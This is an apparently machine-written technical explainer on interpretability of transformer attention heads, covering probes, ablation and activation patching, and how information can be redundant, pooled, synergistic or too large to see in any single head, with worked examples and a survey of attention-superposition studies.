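# How to tell information spread across attention heads from information that is absent

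## Attention heads, and what a test of one head measures

Attention heads are small parallel units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its outputs, often examine heads one at a time to find where a model holds a piece of information, such as whether a noun is singular or which of two names came first. Failing to find the information in any single head does not show that the model lacks it, because it may be spread across several heads.

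### How an attention layer works

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with vectors of 512 numbers; large models now use many more. Each vector starts as a representation of its token alone, and every layer adds its result to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers, which bring in information from other positions, alternate with MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately.

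An attention layer consists of several heads. Write $x_s$ for the residual stream at position $s$. Head $h$ multiplies $x_s$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_s^h$, a key $k_s^h$ and a value $v_s^h$. At position $t$ the head compares its query with the keys at $t$ and at all earlier positions, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one:

$$A^h_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t^h \cdot k_s^h}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

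Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the head's vectors. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$z_h(t) = \sum_s A^h_{t,s}\, v^h_s$$

The vector $z_h(t)$ is the head output. In the 2017 model each attention layer had eight heads, and each head output had 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues joined the eight vectors end to end, which gives the concatenated head outputs, and multiplied the result by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a block $W_O^h$ for each head, and that the layer then does nothing more than add:

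$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_h z_h(t)\, W_O^h$$

(These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does not matter here.)

Everything later in the network reads this sum. No later layer receives the terms separately, so nothing in the architecture forces one function into one head. Suppose two heads in a layer attend to the same positions with the same weights $A_{t,s}$. Writing $W_V^h$ for the matrix that produces the values, their joint contribution is

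$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, x_s \left(W_V^1 W_O^1 + W_V^2 W_O^2\right)$$

and only the sum in the brackets affects the output. One head that copies a word at full strength next to an idle head gives exactly the same result as two heads that each copy it at half strength. The model's training error is the same in both cases, so it gives no direct reason to prefer the tidy arrangement. Elhage and colleagues mention a related case: a head may give a token no weight simply because another head already attends to that token and does the job.

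The architecture allows heads to divide labour cleanly. A head's output often has 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily write to directions that do not overlap. A single head can also do several jobs. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits one head, numbered 9.6, into independent directions and finds separate computations in them, one of which only marks the start of the sequence. We therefore need experiments to find out how functions are distributed across heads.

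### One sentence, three tests

All the tests will use an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022): "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A good language model raises the probability that the next word is "sat". Let the variable V be the verb that followed the first "cat", with two possible values, "sat" and "ran". We look for V at the second "cat" because the model makes its prediction there.

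A well-understood mechanism for predicting "sat" after a second "cat", when "cat sat" appeared earlier, needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains the information that "cat" came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" has a query that matches any position preceded by "cat". It attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the score for "sat" as the next word. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output raises that token's score. Random tokens make this a strict test because the head cannot rely on which words usually go together.

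Someone who suspects a head of carrying V can test it in three ways.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict the variable V from activations, the numbers inside the network. The researcher collects many sentences of the same form, with different animals and places, half with "sat" and half with "ran". She records $z_h$ at the last token of each, trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and scores it on sentences it has not seen. The score shows whether the classifier can read V from this head's output. It should be able to for an induction head that attends to the verb, because that head's output is close to the value vector of "sat" or "ran".

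Ablation replaces the head output with something uninformative and measures what the model loses. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output, or its output on another input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of such a replacement as a difference:

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the component replaced})$$

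where $M$ is some measure of performance. For the cat sentence a natural $M$ is the model's score for "sat" minus its score for "ran". Ablation answers the question: does the model, as it stands, do worse without this head? A large effect still leaves open what the head was contributing. The head might have carried the verb, or something else that the prediction needs, such as the fact that the text is repeating itself.

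Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher runs the model on "The cat ran on the mat. The cat" and saves the head's output at the last token. She then runs the model on the "sat" sentence, replaces the head's output at that token with the saved vector, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the model's prediction shifts towards "ran", the head passes on information about the verb that later layers use. This is the same operation as ablation with a replacement from another input, except that the two inputs differ only in V and the researcher checks whether the output follows the verb.

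Barez and colleagues give a common way to express the result as a fraction. Call the patched input the base and the other input the source:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{base})}{M(\text{source}) - M(\text{base})}$$

Some invented numbers show how to read it. Suppose $M$ is +3 on the "sat" sentence and −3 on the "ran" sentence. If patching one head brings the first figure down from +3 to −3, recovery is 1 and that head accounts for the whole difference. If it only brings it down to +1.5, recovery is 0.25. That could mean that the head plays a minor part in a computation that mostly happens elsewhere. It could also mean that four heads each supply a quarter of the effect, and the figure for one head cannot tell these apart. (The fraction can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not a percentage in the strict sense.)

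### Encoded, used, and located in one head

The three tests support different claims, which papers often conflate. V is encoded at a site if some stated class of decoders can recover it there. It is used if changing it at the site changes the model's output in the way expected from that change. It is located in one head if that head alone accounts for the encoding or the use.

A probe is trained separately from the model it examines, so it can find a variable that the model encodes but does not use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this disconnect as the main limitation of probing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' representations. Belinkov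 also reports that Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations, and that performance did not reliably drop more for the properties that probes predicted most accurately.

A model cannot use information at a site that does not contain it in any form, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. The paper also warns that the encoding a probe finds need not be the one the model uses. A probe may find the verb along one direction of $z_h$ while the later layers read it along another. If erasing the probe's direction then leaves the output unchanged, the experimenter has learned little about whether the model uses the verb.

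Location is a separate claim, and good evidence for the other two does not establish it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) concludes that one property is "used but not localized". Even positive results on a single head can be overinterpreted. In one case in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), ablating a head damaged performance, and restoring its normal activation on the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage. The model's performance depended on the head, but the head did not hold the task's operation in a form that could be moved to another prompt. When the experimenters moved the head's state from a prompt about adding times into a matched prompt about subtracting them, they did not find the specific transfer expected if the head contained the operation.

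### The inference that fails

The mistake at issue here can now be put exactly. A researcher tests every head in a layer and finds:

- For each head $h$, no decoder in the class recovers V from $z_h$.

She concludes:

- No decoder in the class recovers V from $z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_H$ taken together.

Even if no single head reveals V, the heads together may still carry it. Each head may carry too little of V to notice, or the heads may reveal V only in combination. The same problem arises when testing whether the model uses V. If ablating any single head does not hurt the model, removing several at once still might, because each head may have a spare copy elsewhere or later components may make up for the loss. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that if erasing information from a representation leaves performance unchanged, the model may still have used that information, since redundant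 representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

If no linear decoder can read V from the concatenated head outputs, then none can read it from a single head, because a decoder on the concatenated outputs could give the other heads zero weight. A reliable negative result on the whole layer therefore applies to each head, but negative results on single heads, however many, don't rule out decoding V from the whole layer.

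A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, even when it covers a whole representation, but researchers have long been tempted to draw that conclusion. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues wrote something similar in 2017, but added that the property might merely not be encoded in a useful way. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing. The evidence is even weaker for single heads, because each probe covers only a slice of the representation.

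Testing heads one at a time is tempting partly because heads are easy to count. A layer has a fixed number of indexed heads, so a table with one row per head looks like a complete search. The tests also take little compute, and Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations for a single paper. Heads have been the usual unit of study for so long that researchers rarely have to defend the choice, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that attention layers can spread a computation over several heads.

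The best reason to test single heads is that it sometimes works. Induction heads, for example, have a role that can be recognised in a single head. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models without MLP layers, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning, meaning their improvement in predicting late tokens in a text compared with early ones. They also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which is normally the job of a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, then showed the improvement too. For large models, they had no ablations and call their evidence correlational.

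This success is weaker evidence about heads in general than it may seem. The induction head cannot do this task without the previous-token head in an earlier layer, so even this textbook case of a localized function requires two heads. Someone also found this function because it was visible in one head. That kind of search misses functions spread over many heads, so a list of the clear cases cannot show how many spread-out functions there are.

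### Absent from where, and for which decoder?

Single-head tests cannot establish that V is absent, and no better test can settle the question once and for all, because "absent" has no meaning until we specify where, for which decoders, and above what effect size.

The cat sentence shows why the site matters. Before the first attention layer, the vector at the second "cat" depends only on that token and its position, so if the two versions of the sentence differ only in the verb, no decoder can recover the verb from that vector. But the verb is in the model, a few positions earlier, at the token "sat". The input nearly always determines V, so a site that preserves the whole input does too. For almost any variable of interest, it is therefore false to say that "the model does not contain V" without naming a site.

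The class of decoders matters for a similar reason. A sufficiently powerful decoder with access to every position could simply read the sentence for itself and work out V from scratch, whether or not the model had ever done so. A weak decoder might miss a variable that the model represents in a more complicated form. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* deals with this by measuring information relative to a class of probes, a quantity known as V-information (the V here is the name of the class, not the variable). For a class $D$ and a representation $R$ it is

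$$I_D(R \to V) = H_D(V) - H_D(V \mid R)$$

where $H_D(V \mid R)$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any probe in the class can reach when it sees $R$, and $H_D(V)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing it. The same head output can have zero information for linear probes and plenty for nonlinear ones.

Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov describes one camp that prefers simple probes, partly because complex ones may memorise their training data, and another, represented by Pimentel and colleagues, that wants the most complex probe available to get the best estimate of the information present. Simple probes seem the better starting point for testing whether a model has made a variable available to its later layers, but their failure is evidence only against simple encodings. Results also depend on the baseline. *Conditional probing*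 (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a representation adds to what the word's identity already predicts, rather than how well the representation predicts on its own. Measured this way, properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

A test of one head can also miss a small effect. Suppose a probe on one head scores 51% on 400 new sentences, half of them with "sat" and half with "ran". Pure guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the head carrying no information. It is just as consistent with a weak signal that becomes strong when twenty heads are added together. A patching experiment has the same problem when one head shifts the output by less than the output varies between sentences. Calling V absent therefore means only that V is not encoded,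 or not used, at a stated site and above a stated effect size, according to tests that would have detected an effect of that size.

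## How a variable can be in the heads together and invisible in each

Mutual information puts a number on how much of V one head carries and how much all the heads carry together. It measures how far knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Write $Z_h$ for the output of head $h$ at the second "cat", as it varies from sentence to sentence. Then

$$I(V; Z_h) = H(V) - H(V \mid Z_h)$$

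where $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about the verb before anyone looks at the head, and $H(V \mid Z_h)$ is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If "sat" and "ran" are equally likely, $H(V)$ is one bit. A head that settles the verb carries 1 bit and a head unrelated to it carries 0. The formula has the same form as V-information in the previous section, but it puts no limit on the decoder.

For the whole layer the quantity is $I(V; Z_1, \ldots, Z_H)$. It lies somewhere between the highest single-head figure and $H(V)$, and the single-head figures do not determine where. For two heads, the chain rule of information theory shows why:

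$$I(V; Z_1, Z_2) = I(V; Z_1) + I(V; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$$

The last term is the information head 2 adds about $V$ once head 1 is known. It can be much smaller than $I(V; Z_2)$ if head 2 repeats what head 1 carries, or much larger if head 2 is informative only when combined with head 1.

### Redundant heads

Suppose two heads both attend to the verb and copy it. Each carries 1 bit and the pair also carries 1 bit, since the second copy adds nothing to the first. Probes succeed on both heads.

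Ablating one head at a time, by contrast, can make both heads look unimportant. Let $M$ again be the model's score for "sat" minus its score for "ran", and let each head add 1.5 to it when the verb is "sat" and subtract 1.5 when it is "ran". With both heads in place, $M$ is +3 or −3. With either head removed, it is +1.5 or −1.5, so the right verb still scores higher on every sentence. Accuracy therefore doesn't change, although removing both heads would reduce it to chance. $M$ itself halves when one head is removed, unless a later MLP layer turns any signal above some threshold into the same full-strength output, in which case $M$ doesn't change either.

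Patching one head from the "ran" sentence into the "sat" sentence makes the two copies conflict, so $M$ falls from +3 to 0 and recovery is 0.5. With $k$ equal copies, recovery would be $1/k$.

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many relations between tokens a layer can store when the tokens' vectors overlap, and suggests that repeating an important relation across heads may reduce noise. Exact copies would not help, because they would have the same errors. But if the errors differ at least partly, even very poor copies can be useful.

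### Pooled heads

Now let every head carry the verb faintly. Give V the value +1 for "sat" and −1 for "ran", and let $y_h$ be the number that the best linear probe reads from head $h$:

$$y_h = \frac{\delta}{2} V + \varepsilon_h$$

The noise $\varepsilon_h$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so changing the verb shifts the reading by $\delta$ standard deviations. If $\delta = 0.3$, a probe that guesses "sat" whenever $y_h$ is positive is right with probability $\Phi(0.15)$, or 56%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the 400 test sentences of the earlier example, this is 2.4 standard deviations above chance, which would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for testing 64 heads.

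Averaging the readings of $H$ heads leaves the signal at $\delta/2$ but shrinks the noise. Suppose the noise in any two heads has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then made up of $H$ variances of 1 and $H(H-1)$ covariances of $\rho$:

$$\frac{H + H(H-1)\rho}{H^2} = \frac{1 + (H-1)\rho}{H}$$

Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives the accuracy of the joint probe:

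$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{H}{1 + (H-1)\rho}}\right)$$

Equal weights are the best choice here because the heads are interchangeable. With $\delta = 0.3$ the formula gives:

| Heads | Independent noise | Noise correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 62% | 60% |
| 16 | 73% | 65% |
| 64 | 88% | 67% |
| 256 | 99% | 68% |

With independent noise, 64 heads that are each barely better than guessing reach 88% accuracy together. Each head carries 0.016 bits, and the whole layer carries 0.61. A correlation of only 0.1 between the heads' noise removes most of the gain. The 64 heads then do only as well as about nine independent ones, and adding more heads can't raise the accuracy above $\Phi(\delta / 2\sqrt{\rho})$, just over 68%. Some correlation seems likely in a real layer, since all its heads read the same residual stream and a change of animal or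 place that disturbs one head may disturb the others too. Weak signals in many heads therefore may not add up to a strong one.

Intervening on one head at a time reveals almost nothing here. If later layers read the average of the 64 independent heads, removing one head lowers accuracy from 88.5% to 88.3%, and patching one gives an average recovery of 1/64.

Shared noise can also help. Suppose "sat" raises the reading in 32 heads and lowers it by the same amount in the other 32, while the shared noise pushes all 64 in the same direction. A decoder that subtracts one group from the other keeps the signal and cancels the shared noise. It reaches about 90%, slightly more than with independent noise.

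### Synergistic heads that a linear decoder can read

In the extreme version of this subtraction, one head carries the variable hidden by noise, and another carries only the same noise. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in which one letter is encrypted and another explains how to decrypt it, so neither reveals the message alone.

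Suppose head 1 carries $V + N$ and head 2 carries $N$, where $N$ is an unrelated property of the sentence, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. In head 1 the verb shifts the reading by 1 in either direction against noise of 10, so a probe's accuracy is $\Phi(0.1)$, or 54%, and the head carries 0.007 bits about the verb. Head 2 carries no information about the verb, so its probe stays at chance. But $Z_1 - Z_2$ equals $V$ exactly, so the pair carries the full bit. Nearly all of it, 0.993 bits, is in the term $I(V; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$.

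A transformer can do the subtraction without extra computation, because an attention layer already adds its heads' outputs. Suppose head 1 writes $V + N$ along some direction of the residual stream and head 2 writes $-N$ along the same direction. The sum is $V$, so later layers receive $V$ without $N$.

A joint decoder must learn its weights for both heads at once. Screening the heads one by one and training a joint probe only on those that beat chance would discard head 2 and lose the variable.

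Ablation finds this case, but its results are easy to misread. Removing head 2 leaves later layers with $V + N$, and the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 54%. Removing head 1 leaves only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. By this measure, head 2 seems to carry the verb almost as much as head 1 does, though it has no information about the verb.

The result of patching depends on how the researcher pairs the inputs. If the "sat" and "ran" sentences are otherwise identical, they have the same $N$. Patching head 1 then replaces $V + N$ with the other verb's value plus the same noise, so the noise still cancels and recovery is 1. Patching head 2 gives a recovery of 0, which is correct because head 2 does not carry the verb. If the sentences also differ in $N$, the noise no longer cancels. Recovery for head 1 still averages 1, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about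 7, so a small experiment would show only scatter.

### Synergistic heads that a linear decoder cannot read

For a nonlinear case, let the variable V be whether a noun and a verb differ in grammatical number. Head 1 holds a bit $b_1$, which is 1 if the noun is plural, and head 2 holds a bit $b_2$, which is 1 if the verb is plural. V is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, V is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only one of the bits is known. Each head alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about V, while the two together carry 1 bit.

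A linear probe on both heads computes a score $s = w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + c$. Its scores on the two matching combinations, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. So do its scores on the two mismatched ones, (1,0) and (0,1). No choice of weights can make the average score higher for one value of V than for the other, and a probe trained on log loss does best by setting both weights to zero and giving every input a probability of 50%. (A straight line can still put three of the four combinations on the right side, so a lucky fit may reach 75% accuracy. Log loss shows that such a probe has learned nothing.)

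The failure is specific to linear decoders. A probe that also receives the product of the bits can read V exactly, since $V = b_1 + b_2 - 2 b_1 b_2$. An MLP layer needs only two units for the job:

$$V = \max(0,\, b_1 + b_2) - 2\max(0,\, b_1 + b_2 - 1)$$

The heads in this example arguably do not represent agreement. They represent two numbers, from which a later layer may or may not work out agreement. Any two heads that hold two independent bits together also hold the XOR of those bits, whether or not the model ever computes it. Synergy in this sense shows that V is encoded at the site, not that the model uses it.

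If the model does compute the XOR from these heads, replacing either head with its average reduces accuracy to chance. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that redundant information survives the loss of a part, whereas losing a single part can destroy synergistic information.

Patching one head here gives the same average recovery as patching one of two redundant copies. When two inputs differ in V, exactly one of their bits differs. Patching head 1 flips the output completely if that bit is $b_1$ and does nothing if it is $b_2$, so recovery averages 0.5 over random pairs. The individual results differ, because they are all 0.5 for the copies and either 0 or 1 for the XOR.

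The XOR example also extends to more than two heads. Suppose ten heads each carry one independent bit, and V is 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1. Any nine of the heads together carry no information about V, so testing heads in pairs, or in any group smaller than ten, would not find it.

### Partial information decomposition

A quick way to compare the cases is to subtract the single-head figures from the joint one. This gives $1 - 2 = -1$ bit for two copies, $1 - 0 = +1$ for the XOR, and almost as much for the noise-cancelling heads. But a layer can contain both kinds of arrangement, and then the difference is misleading. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example that fits heads well. Let V consist of three random bits. Head 1 holds the first bit, the second bit, and the XOR of the third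 with a random bit $N$. Head 2 holds the second bit and $N$. Head 1 then carries 2 bits about V, head 2 carries 1, and together they carry 3, so the difference is zero. It would also be zero if each head held only its own part of V.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, traced the problem to redundancy and synergy cancelling each other, and introduced partial information decomposition to separate them. For two heads it has four parts. The redundant part $R$ is available from either head, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ come from one head only, and the synergistic part $S$ comes only from the two together:

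$$I(V; Z_1) = R + U_1$$

$$I(V; Z_2) = R + U_2$$

$$I(V; Z_1, Z_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves $S - R$, the difference computed above. In Halder and colleagues' example, the first bit is unique to head 1, the second is redundant and the third is synergistic, so $R$ and $S$ are both 1 and cancel.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Standard information theory gives the left-hand sides but does not define any of the parts, so solving the equations requires choosing a definition for one of them. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals since 2010 and find no consensus.

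The simplest rule, which Riedl and Rosas use, sets $R$ to the smaller of the two single-head figures. Williams and Beer's original rule applies the same idea to each value of V separately and then averages. Critics soon objected that this approach compares amounts of information and ignores whether the content is the same. If V is a pair of independent bits and each head holds a different one, each head carries 1 bit, so the approach reports 1 bit of redundancy even though the heads have no information in common.

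Others think that some redundancy is reasonable even here. Suppose the four values of V are labeled A (00), B (01), C (10) and D (11). If both bits are 0, head 1 rules out C and D and head 2 rules out B and D, so both rule out D. The mathematics does not force a choice between the two views, but someone who studies how a model divides a variable among its heads will probably find the first more useful, because "each head holds its own half" and "both heads hold a copy" are different findings.

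The choice of measure has a large effect on the result. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, applied nine measures to one small example. Restated in terms of heads, V is 0 half the time, and both heads then read 0. Otherwise V is 1 and exactly one head, chosen at random, reads 1. Each head alone carries 0.311 bits about V, and the pair carries 1 bit. Depending on the measure, the redundancy ranges from −0.085 to 0.311 bits and the synergy from 0.292 to 0.689 bits.

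Pooled heads do not fit neatly into any one category. Two of the 64 weak heads with independent noise carry 0.0160 bits each and 0.0318 bits together. Under the minimum rule, 0.0160 of this is redundant, 0.0157 is synergistic and none is unique. Lyu and colleagues' definition compares the real heads with imaginary ones whose noise is independent once V is known. These heads already have independent noise, so their synergy is zero and almost everything they carry counts as unique. Researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the heads are synergistic.

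With more than two heads, the framework leads to contradictions. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that the parts cannot all be non-negative if the measure also gives the intuitive answer for the pair of independent bits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) found a conflict even among properties that each extend a basic feature of standard information theory. Lyu and colleagues show how the problem arises using three heads that hold $b_1$, $b_2$ and their XOR, where V is all three bits. V contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of its components determine the third. But each component is also 1 bit of synergy between the other two, so the synergies add up to 3 bits.

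The full calculation also quickly becomes impractical as heads are added. It has 4 parts for two heads, 18 for three and nearly eight million for six. Riedl and Rosas call it intractable from six upward. Even for two sources, vectors of continuous numbers require approximate methods. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained neural networks to estimate the parts for image and text inputs. Work on heads has so far used pairs, and Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in how the sizes of two heads' outputs change over time, not in what the outputs carry about a named variable.

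Riedl and Rosas argue that the decomposition is a useful vocabulary even where nobody can compute it. That seems right for clear cases such as copies and XOR, where the names help and there is little dispute about the numbers. For a real layer, it is safer to report the single-head and joint figures, along with the decoder used to estimate them, because those figures do not depend on which of the 19 definitions is used.

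### The dimension limit

One more case needs neither noise nor synergy. A variable may simply be too large for one head. Suppose V is a vector, such as a description of the verb by 100 properties that vary independently, each with variance 1. A head output of 64 numbers goes into a linear decoder:

$$\hat{V} = W z_h + c$$

The matrix $W$ has 100 rows but only 64 columns, so its rank is at most 64, and all its predictions lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional space. Even the best possible decoder misses any variation outside that subspace, so it recovers at most 64% of the total variance. Multiplying by the head's output matrix first does not help, because the result has as many numbers as the residual stream but still varies in at most 64 directions.

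Two such heads together have 128 numbers, enough for all 100 components. A linear probe on the pair could be perfect while no probe on one head could exceed 64%. The low score on each head would then reflect the head's size, not a weak or noisy signal.

This limit applies to recovering many independent values with a linear map, not to choosing one item from a long list. Two numbers are enough to tell 100 verbs apart if each verb is a different point on a circle, because a linear classifier can give each verb the highest score at its own point. Nonlinear decoders can also sometimes get past the limit, for instance when only a few of the 100 components are active at once. Adler's work concerns a separate limit, on where heads can attend rather than how much their outputs can carry.

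### What each single-head test misses

The table applies the three tests to the worked examples, assuming that later layers use the heads in the way described.

| Case | Probe on one head | Ablation of one head | Patching of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: two copies | Finds V in both | Misses it: accuracy unchanged | Partial: recovery 0.5 on every pair |
| Pooled: 64 weak heads, independent noise | Easily misses it: 56% | Misses it: accuracy falls by 0.2 points | Misses it: recovery about 0.016 |
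| Synergistic, linear: $V+N$ and $N$ | Easily misses it: 54% and 50% | Large effect for both heads, including the one without V | Finds head 1 if the inputs share $N$; otherwise mostly scatter |
| Synergistic, nonlinear: XOR | Misses it: 0 bits in each head | Large effect for both heads | 0 or 1 depending on the pair, 0.5 on average |
| Too large: 100 components over two heads | Finds at most 64% of the variance | Shows only the loss of that head's share | Moves only that head's share |

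## How often trained transformers spread a computation over several heads

Researchers have studied which of the possible ways of holding a variable described above training produces, both in toy models small enough to examine in full and by breaking the attention layers of language models into smaller parts. Heads clearly share work, but it is much less clear how often they share it so thoroughly that looking at any single head would not reveal what the group is doing.

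Most of this research concerns attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer runs more attention operations than it has heads by spreading operations over shared heads. An operation here is a rule about which positions to read and what to write, such as "find the token that followed this one last time and raise its score". The idea comes from work on neurons, where a network can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are active at once. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) predict from the hypothesis that a single operation should involve several heads and that a single head should take part in several operations. Neither alone would establish superposition. For example, if twelve heads jointly run three operations, the operations are distributed but not in superposition, because there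 are more heads than operations.

### Toy models

The first demonstration appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form A … B → C, in which the next token is likely to be C if the current token is B and A appeared somewhere earlier.

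The experiment used skip-trigrams that are hard for a single head, such as "keep … in" → "mind" and "keep … at" → "bay". A head that attends to "keep" computes its value vector from "keep" alone, so the current token can change how strongly the head attends to "keep", but it cannot make the head write "mind" in one case and "bay" in the other. Anthropic calls such patterns OV-incoherent, after the output and value matrices. When the data contained more of these patterns than the model had heads, the model encoded each pattern in at least two heads.

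Some invented numbers show how two heads can handle three such patterns. Add "keep … up" → "appearances", and suppose that the heads change the scores of the three possible next words as follows when they read "keep":

| | "mind" | "bay" | "appearances" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +10 | +7 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | +7 | +10 |

1. At "in", only head 1 reads "keep". The scores are 10, 7 and 0, so "mind" wins.
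2. At "up", only head 2 reads it. The scores are 0, 7 and 10, so "appearances" wins.
3. At "at", both heads read it. The scores are 10, 14 and 10, so "bay" wins.

A head that does not read "keep" attends to the first token instead and writes nothing. If these are the only candidates, the right word gets a probability of at least 95% each time. More patterns would fit if the heads could also read "keep" at partial strength, but the margins between the words would shrink. Someone who watched only head 1 would see it favour "mind" at the token "at", where the model predicts "bay". Anthropic warned of this kind of error and advised caution when studying a single head in isolation.

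In July 2023 Anthropic revised its reading of its own model after showing that two heads were enough for the whole task. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023) describes the solution, in which one head writes a prediction and the other cancels it if the source token is not the one that all the skip-trigrams share. Each head then has its own job, and Anthropic concluded that this was more like building a complex feature out of two simple ones than like spreading one feature over several heads. The same objection applies to the three-pattern example, since "bay" is just the sum of the two heads' rules. Whether to call that superposition depends on whether a list of operations describes the layer more simply than a list of heads does.

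*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposed a different reason for heads to share work. In its task, the current token is always the same, and the right answer depends on a combination of earlier tokens. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task with perfect accuracy by using the softmax as an if-else rule. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that scores token A far above token B attends to A if A is present and to B otherwise. The information it copies can therefore depend on tokens it does not attend to.

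Two such heads can detect that A and B are both present, which a sum of separate contributions from A and B could not do. Suppose that when both are present, head 1 attends to A and head 2 attends to B. Head 1 adds 5 to the score of some word when it attends to A and subtracts 5 when it attends to B, and head 2 does the reverse. If only one of A and B is present, both heads attend to it and their contributions cancel. If both are present, each head adds 5 and the score rises by 10. Examined alone, head 1 seems to raise the word's score after A and lower it after B, but the pair raises the score only when A and B are both present.

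Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) returned to the question with a model closer to the original idea. The team invented five attention operations, each with a sparse attention pattern and sparse output and value weights, and applied all five to generate data. A smaller model had to reproduce the results with two heads. It received the five attention patterns as input, learned a matrix that mixed them down to two, and used the same matrix to mix the weights. The five operations formed a regular geometric pattern over the two heads, much as features do over neurons in earlier toy models. The effect mostly disappeared when the output and value weights were dense.

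This setup makes superposition easier than it would be in a real transformer. The model receives ready-made attention patterns and adds them up, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys and apply a softmax. *Gated Attention Blocks* started instead from a trained toy model. It trained a modified attention block to imitate the original, with a penalty that favoured sparse use of heads, and mapped each spread-out skip-trigram back to a single modified head. These results show that heads can share operations under pressure, but the researchers chose that pressure, so the results don't measure how much of it there is in a language model.

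### A task where theory predicts the answer

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, trained transformers on data for which the ideal computation is known exactly. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to update its estimate of each factor separately, and it represents the factors in non-overlapping directions of the residual stream.

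Trained transformers need not spread a computation over several heads. The theory fixes only the total that the heads contribute to each factor, not how they divide it. In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to update one factor, and some contributed to several factors at once. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

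To recover the total, the study introduces effective subspace attention, a number that combines how strongly the heads attend to a position with what they pass on from it. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose head $h$ passes on the part of the residual stream that holds factor $f$, multiplied by a gain $g_h^f$. The influence of position $s$ on position $t$ for this factor is then

$$E^f_{t,s} = \sum_h g_h^f\, A^h_{t,s}$$

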